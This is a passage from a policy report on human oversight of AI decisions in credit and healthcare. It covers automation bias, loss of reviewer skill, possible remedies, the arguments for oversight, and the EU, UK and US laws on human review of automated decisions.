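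Later evidence shows that doctors can also trust a language model too much. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

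The trial was small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own errors. Still, training alone didn't protect these physicians, even though they were free to ignore the recommendations.

In the best-known study in real clinics, the model reviewed the clinicians' decisions instead of the other way around. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. Clinicians recorded their findings and decisions as usual. For one group, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the record in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem seemed. The clinician could then change the decision or keep it.

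Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who reported feeling better didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI took part in the study. The raters judged what clinicians had written down, and the program may have improved the records more than the care itself. Penda also coached its staff and tracked how often they left red warnings unresolved, so the program may not account for all of the improvement.

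Under Penda's arrangement, the clinician makes her own decision first, and the model interrupts her only when it finds a problem. This may work for a treatment decision that a clinician makes anyway, but it would save a lender no labour, because an underwriter would have to assess every application first.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who start out better than a model may not stay better. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a decline in skill at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen while a physician examines the bowel, and physicians used it for some patients but not others.

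The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 19 physicians were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The physicians may have become used to the system's markers and searched less carefully without them. But the study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload could also explain the decline. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, such as patients' age and sex. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so the physicians may have changed their habits instead, which could be easier to reverse.

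A small decline in reviewers' ability to find errors could make review harmful. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers correct 40% of its errors and overturn 4% of its right outputs. In 10,000 cases, they remove 400 errors and add 360. If their ability to find errors then fell by a fifth, roughly the size of the decline in Poland, they would remove only 320, and review would add more errors than it removed. A hospital that measured its reviewers only when it introduced the model wouldn't notice the decline.

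### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, in which a person starts from a number or answer she has seen and adjusts it too little. A radiologist who sees "probably benign" before examining the image may look for signs that confirm it. Anchoring can explain both the results with wrong mammogram suggestions and the influence of a discriminatory model on bank staff who mostly ignored it.

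Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a model with a 1% error rate face the same problem, which is worse than the earlier table suggests because *c* may fall as the model improves.

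Time pressure leaves reviewers little chance to disagree. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of specialists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. At 15 seconds each, one person could review 10,000 outputs in about 42 hours. If she spent half an hour on each, as the Chinese loan officers do, she would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

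The last cause is that the reviewer may have nothing to add, as when an underwriter sees only the credit file that the model has already scored. She is more useful if she knows something that isn't in the file. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by the German research institute HIIG, gives the example of parents whose income has fallen because they are on parental leave. A fixed rule might reject their mortgage application, but a risk analyst can consider that they will soon return to work.

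### Whether the remedies work

A remedy that makes reviewers more suspicious will usually raise *c*, but it may also raise *f*. Showing that reviewers catch more of the model's errors is therefore not enough to show that the remedy helps.

The most common proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have become anchored to their own first answer instead.

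In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a language model. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first got 85% right, those who gave their own first got 82%, and those without the model got 75%. The order made no clear difference. But the model was strong, and giving an opinion before seeing the model's should matter most when the model is wrong.

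Other designs also slow the reviewer down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants still accepted some wrong advice and liked these designs less. If required to decide first, a busy clinician might soon learn to type any answer just to see the output.

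Because real errors are rare, a hospital can plant known errors in the model outputs a radiologist reviews and tell her afterwards whether she caught them, after making sure that no planted output can reach a patient. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that short bursts of images with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers find more of the rare targets that followed. However, much of the difference in how often people found rare and common targets came from how willing they were to say that they had seen something, so a remedy of this kind may also produce more false alarms.

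Test cases are also useful for measurement. If a radiologist catches 40 of 100 planted errors, the hospital can estimate *c* to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring *f* takes far more cases because wrong overrides are rare. Estimating a 3% rate to within half a percentage point would require about 4,500 right outputs. The hospital can get an answer sooner by asking independent experts to judge a random sample of real overrides and checking whether more than half were right.

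Lenders have a harder time, because they can check an overturned refusal against the borrower's later repayments, but not an overturned approval.

To improve, reviewers need to know whether the AI's decisions and their own were right. Participants in the European experiment complained in later interviews that they didn't get this feedback, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment didn't test this.

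The Chinese lender tried a form of this in July 2024, when it began judging loan officers partly on whether their loans defaulted, rather than mainly on how many they approved. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less damage. But tiredness and reluctance to trust the model did more damage, possibly because officers worried about blame. Chen and colleagues compared the periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

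Explanations have a mixed record in helping people review a model's output. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which explanations improved evaluators' decisions and reduced gender bias when evaluators also had a lot of information about the applicant. A loan evaluator can compare a stated reason with the applicant's file and may see that it makes no sense, whereas a heat map over a lung gives a clinician much less to check.

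Finally, reviewers need enough time and the authority to act on their conclusions. In the German banks that HIIG studied, front-desk staff can't change a clear approval or refusal, but risk analysts can decide unclear cases. Some staff didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, which makes it hard to guess where it might fail. Formal authority may not be enough either. The European professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An underwriter also has a good reason to accept the model's output if they must justify every override to a manager but never have to justify an acceptance.

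## Reasons and legal duties for human oversight

Many laws require lenders, hospitals or insurers to involve a person in automated decisions, even though reviewers often fail to improve on a model's output. These laws are meant partly to catch errors, but supporters also argue that someone must answer for a decision, that the affected person should be able to contest it, and that some choices depend on values instead of predictions.

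### What each argument asks of reviewers

The first argument is that people catch unusual cases. Suppose a credit bureau has put somebody else's missed payment in our applicant's file. The model treats the record as correct, but an underwriter who phones her might discover the mistake. This argument depends on how well reviewers perform, because they also overturn some correct outputs. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, acknowledge that reviewers may rely too much on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still consider review a preferable extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. But review isn't a safeguard if it adds more errors than it removes. The argument is strongest when the reviewer can get information the model doesn't have.

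The second argument is about responsibility. Legal liability compensates victims and deters carelessness, and as Corrêa and colleagues point out, software can neither pay compensation nor fear punishment. However, a bank can compensate victims and be deterred by penalties without having anyone review individual loans. A US lender that sends an inaccurate adverse action notice breaks the law whether an employee or a program chose the reasons. The argument supports holding the company responsible, and perhaps a named manager, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every decision. It would be unfair to hold an individual reviewer legally responsible for an error she had no realistic chance of noticing.

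The third argument is that people should be able to give their side. This has some value even if the decision stays the same, because the applicant learns the reasons and someone has to consider her reply. But it would have little value if the reviewer never changed any decisions.

Reviewing contested cases is also a better use of a reviewer's time than reviewing a random selection. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 60 of those 100 contest the decision, along with 90 of the other 900, then 40% of the contested refusals are wrong. Reviewers who correct 40% of the wrong refusals they see could mistakenly overturn up to 27% of the right ones before they added more errors than they removed. If they reviewed all 1,000 refusals and corrected the same share of the wrong ones, they could mistakenly overturn only 4.4% of the right ones. Reviewers who see only contested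 cases can therefore make mistakes at a higher rate and still reduce the total number of errors, and the applicant may bring new evidence too. But the 40 wrongly refused people who don't contest the decision get no help, and they may be the ones who know least about their rights.

The fourth argument is that some choices have no correct answer for a model to predict. An accurate estimate of cancer risk, for example, doesn't settle whether a frail man should have a biopsy. A lender's cut-off similarly reflects a judgement about how many defaults to accept to approve more people who would repay. This argument doesn't depend on how accurately a reviewer predicts. But it mainly supports letting patients choose their treatment and having accountable people set the cut-offs. If each underwriter applied her own values to each loan, two identical applicants could get different decisions.

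Empathy falls partly under this argument and partly under the third. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a struggling student, learns that he has a learning disability or is caring for his siblings, and gives him more time. The teacher gains information a grading program lacked, and she also decides that ignoring it would be unfair.

| Argument | Does it depend on reviewers' accuracy? | Oversight it best supports |
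|---|---|---|
| People catch unusual cases | Yes | Review of cases where people know more than the model |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Only if the individual reviewer takes the blame | Liability for the company |
| The affected person can contest it | Partly | Review on request |
| Some choices involve values | No | Human control of cut-offs, and patient choice |

### How oversight can protect a flawed tool

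Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them and that, as a result, requiring oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it. The agency and the vendor can point to the official who makes the final decision instead of defending the algorithm.

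In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he couldn't examine how COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, had calculated his risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided that the score wasn't the deciding factor and that judges received written warnings about its limits. The judge's discretion helped justify using the program, but neither the discretion nor the warnings made the score more accurate.

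Green supports his first claim better than his second. Experiments can measure whether people correct a model's errors, but it is much harder to find out whether agencies would buy fewer bad tools if no one could promise human oversight. Some might buy the same tools and use them without review.

His alternative has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most oversight rules only require it to appoint a reviewer.

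A hospital could apply the first stage by having its own clinicians decide cases with and without a program, including some that the program gets wrong. If they accepted most of the wrong outputs, the hospital would have to redesign the review, limit the program to other cases or not use it. The second stage is harder to transfer, because the public doesn't vote on a private lender's software, but a regulator could demand the same evidence. A test before adoption can't guarantee that reviewers keep their skills afterwards, so the hospital would need to repeat it. If the program is good, waiting for proof also leaves patients with the existing care and its mistakes.

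### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human oversight can put responsibility on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She thinks the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its designers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve that should have closed automatically jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

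Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made it worse, but they had acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

A radiologist could end up in a similar position. Suppose a vendor trains a program on unsuitable images, the hospital sets the cut-off too high, and its managers give her only a few seconds for each scan the program marks as normal. If she misses a tumour, she could be blamed because she signed the report. Elish's case studies show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often this happens. Physicians probably face a greater risk than underwriters, because patients can sue them personally and a licensing board can discipline them.

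### Delay and worse decisions

Review also takes time and money. A bank's customers pay for extra underwriters through higher interest rates, and applicants who need a loan urgently have to wait. On a hospital ward, a sepsis alert held for a physician's approval could arrive too late to help.

The reviewer may also make a worse decision than the model, as human underwriters did with risky car loans, or bring in her own prejudices. These objections are strong when the law requires someone to review every case, but much weaker when someone reviews a case only at the applicant's request, since most approved borrowers have no reason to ask.

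### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law follows this second approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

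The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a lender could have an employee approve whatever the model recommends. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, token review doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed a different loophole on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but claimed the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The data protection authority in the state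 of Hesse declined to act, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would have no duty to explain its score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

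The Court didn't define how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. In FinRegLab's example of score bands, a lender that automatically rejects everyone below 600 almost certainly draws on the score strongly enough. If an underwriter studies payslips and bank statements before deciding on an applicant in the middle band, the score probably isn't the decision. The case is harder if the underwriter nearly always follows the score, but adding an employee at the end of the process doesn't automatically take the score outside Article 22. The later ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) established what explanation a person can demand once the article applies.

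The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception. The proposal is part of a wider package of changes to digital law, and the AI part took effect in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported afterwards that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

### Human intervention in consumer credit

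The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) will soon give borrowers in the EU a broader right to human intervention. According to a summary by European Parliament staff, consumers can obtain it whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if the assessment isn't solely automated. The lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee sign off the result.

According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, intervention includes the consumer's right to get a clear explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must also tell her that she has this right. If our applicant's file contained somebody else's missed payment, she could show the reviewer her bank statements and ask for a new decision.

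Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Monthio's *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders* reports that Denmark's parliament has approved its law, which takes effect the same day. Most of the directive won't apply to credit agreements that already exist then. The text on Lawplayer lists a few provisions that will apply to existing open-ended agreements, such as credit cards, but the right to human intervention isn't among them. Mortgages fall under a separate directive.

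The right to a review doesn't guarantee a good review. The reviewer could look at the same file, see the same low score and confirm the refusal within a minute. The quality of reviews will depend heavily on how national courts and regulators interpret the duty to review.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, who uses it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as well as most medical devices that use AI to help with diagnosis.

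Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III, such as a credit model, to make or help make decisions about them.

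Neither article generally requires a person to review every case. A bank could let its model decide loans automatically while staff monitor the results, if this is adequate for the risk, but applicants would still have individual rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. Corrêa and colleagues criticise how the AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole. They also note that the Act doesn't directly regulate liability, but that its division of duties will influence who is held responsible.

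Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It covers people who believe that a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated, such as when an underwriter relied on the score. But it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so our patient with a cough couldn't use it to ask how a scan-reading program had influenced his treatment.

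These duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026 for credit models and a year later for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| | Credit scoring | AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
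| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | Yes | No, unless Annex III also lists the use |

The Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether it already covered her lender's model.

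The Omnibus also exempts some older systems. The Act's high-risk duties apply to a credit model that a lender already uses before 2 December 2027 only if the model's design later changes significantly. Lenders often retrain their models, and the text leaves unclear whether retraining on new borrowers counts as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

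Two other changes could weaken oversight. First, by August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act duties for products such as medical devices because existing safety laws already provide equal protection. These limits can cover the provider's duty in Article 14, but not the hospital's duty in Article 26. Second, companies originally had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures that support this understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty to assign competent people to high-risk systems remains.

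### The UK, California and insurance denials

Britain and several US states have chosen different points at which a person must get involved:

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Human intervention if the person asks | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions made without human involvement | An opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a person instead | In effect since January 2026, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
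| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | A physician or other qualified clinician decides any denial, delay or change | In force since January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Decisions that care isn't necessary or appropriate | Software may not make a denial, even in part | In force since September 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Denials based on medical necessity | A medical director reviews each one individually | In force since July 2026 |

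The UK reform now allows automated decisions in general, subject to safeguards, where the old law generally banned them with some exceptions. A British lender no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific law to automate refusals, but it must tell applicants about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene. The old restrictions mostly remain for sensitive data, including health data, so the change affects lenders more than hospitals.

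California's regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. But the state's privacy law exempts personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, as well as much medical information. The regulations will therefore not apply to many ordinary loan applications and hospital decisions.

The insurance laws are the strictest, but they restrict only denials, so an insurer can still let software approve a treatment immediately. Limiting the rule to denials makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave a patient without care. It also avoids most of the delay that human review of every claim would cause. California also requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, so an insurer can't base its decision only on data about a group.

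These state laws don't apply to the health plans that many large US employers fund themselves, because federal law exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Two people who work for different companies in the same city may have the same insurer handling their claims, but only one of the two people may have the right to a clinician's decision.

### What separates a review from a signature

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had flagged the claims as mismatches between the diagnosis and the treatment, and the doctors could sign the denials in batches. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the figures are right, a physician was formally responsible for each denial but couldn't have read the patient's file.

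A reviewer first needs information beyond the score. An underwriter who sees only "high risk" can't tell whether the model has counted a missed payment that belongs to someone else. California's privacy regulations count a person as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The reasons behind the score may also help, but the reviewer still needs the underlying records.

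The human reviewer must also be competent in the task itself, not just trained on the software. A physician who knows how the program works but has never treated the patient's condition may not recognise bad advice. The California insurance law therefore requires someone competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues.

Laws specify time less than any other condition of oversight. Neither the AI Act's oversight articles nor California's definition sets a minimum review time, and Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of rules on the duration of oversight among the Act's weaknesses. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A fixed minimum could waste time, since some files take seconds and others take an hour. But a regulator could ask for a log of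 review times and investigate any review too short for someone to have opened the file.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to change the result in practice. Her authority means little if her bonus depends on clearing cases quickly, or if the software requires a written page to disagree but only one click to agree. Arizona's law requires medical directors to use independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on someone else's recommendation. However, a director who works for the insurer still has a reason to protect its budget.

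A regulator can't tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers are exercising judgment. If they change only one decision in 200, they may be approving whatever the model recommends, or the model may be right 99.5% of the time. The regulator could look at whether overrides cluster among a few employees, whether managers later reverse them, and how often people who contest a decision win. It could also have the company insert cases with known errors and check whether reviewers catch them.
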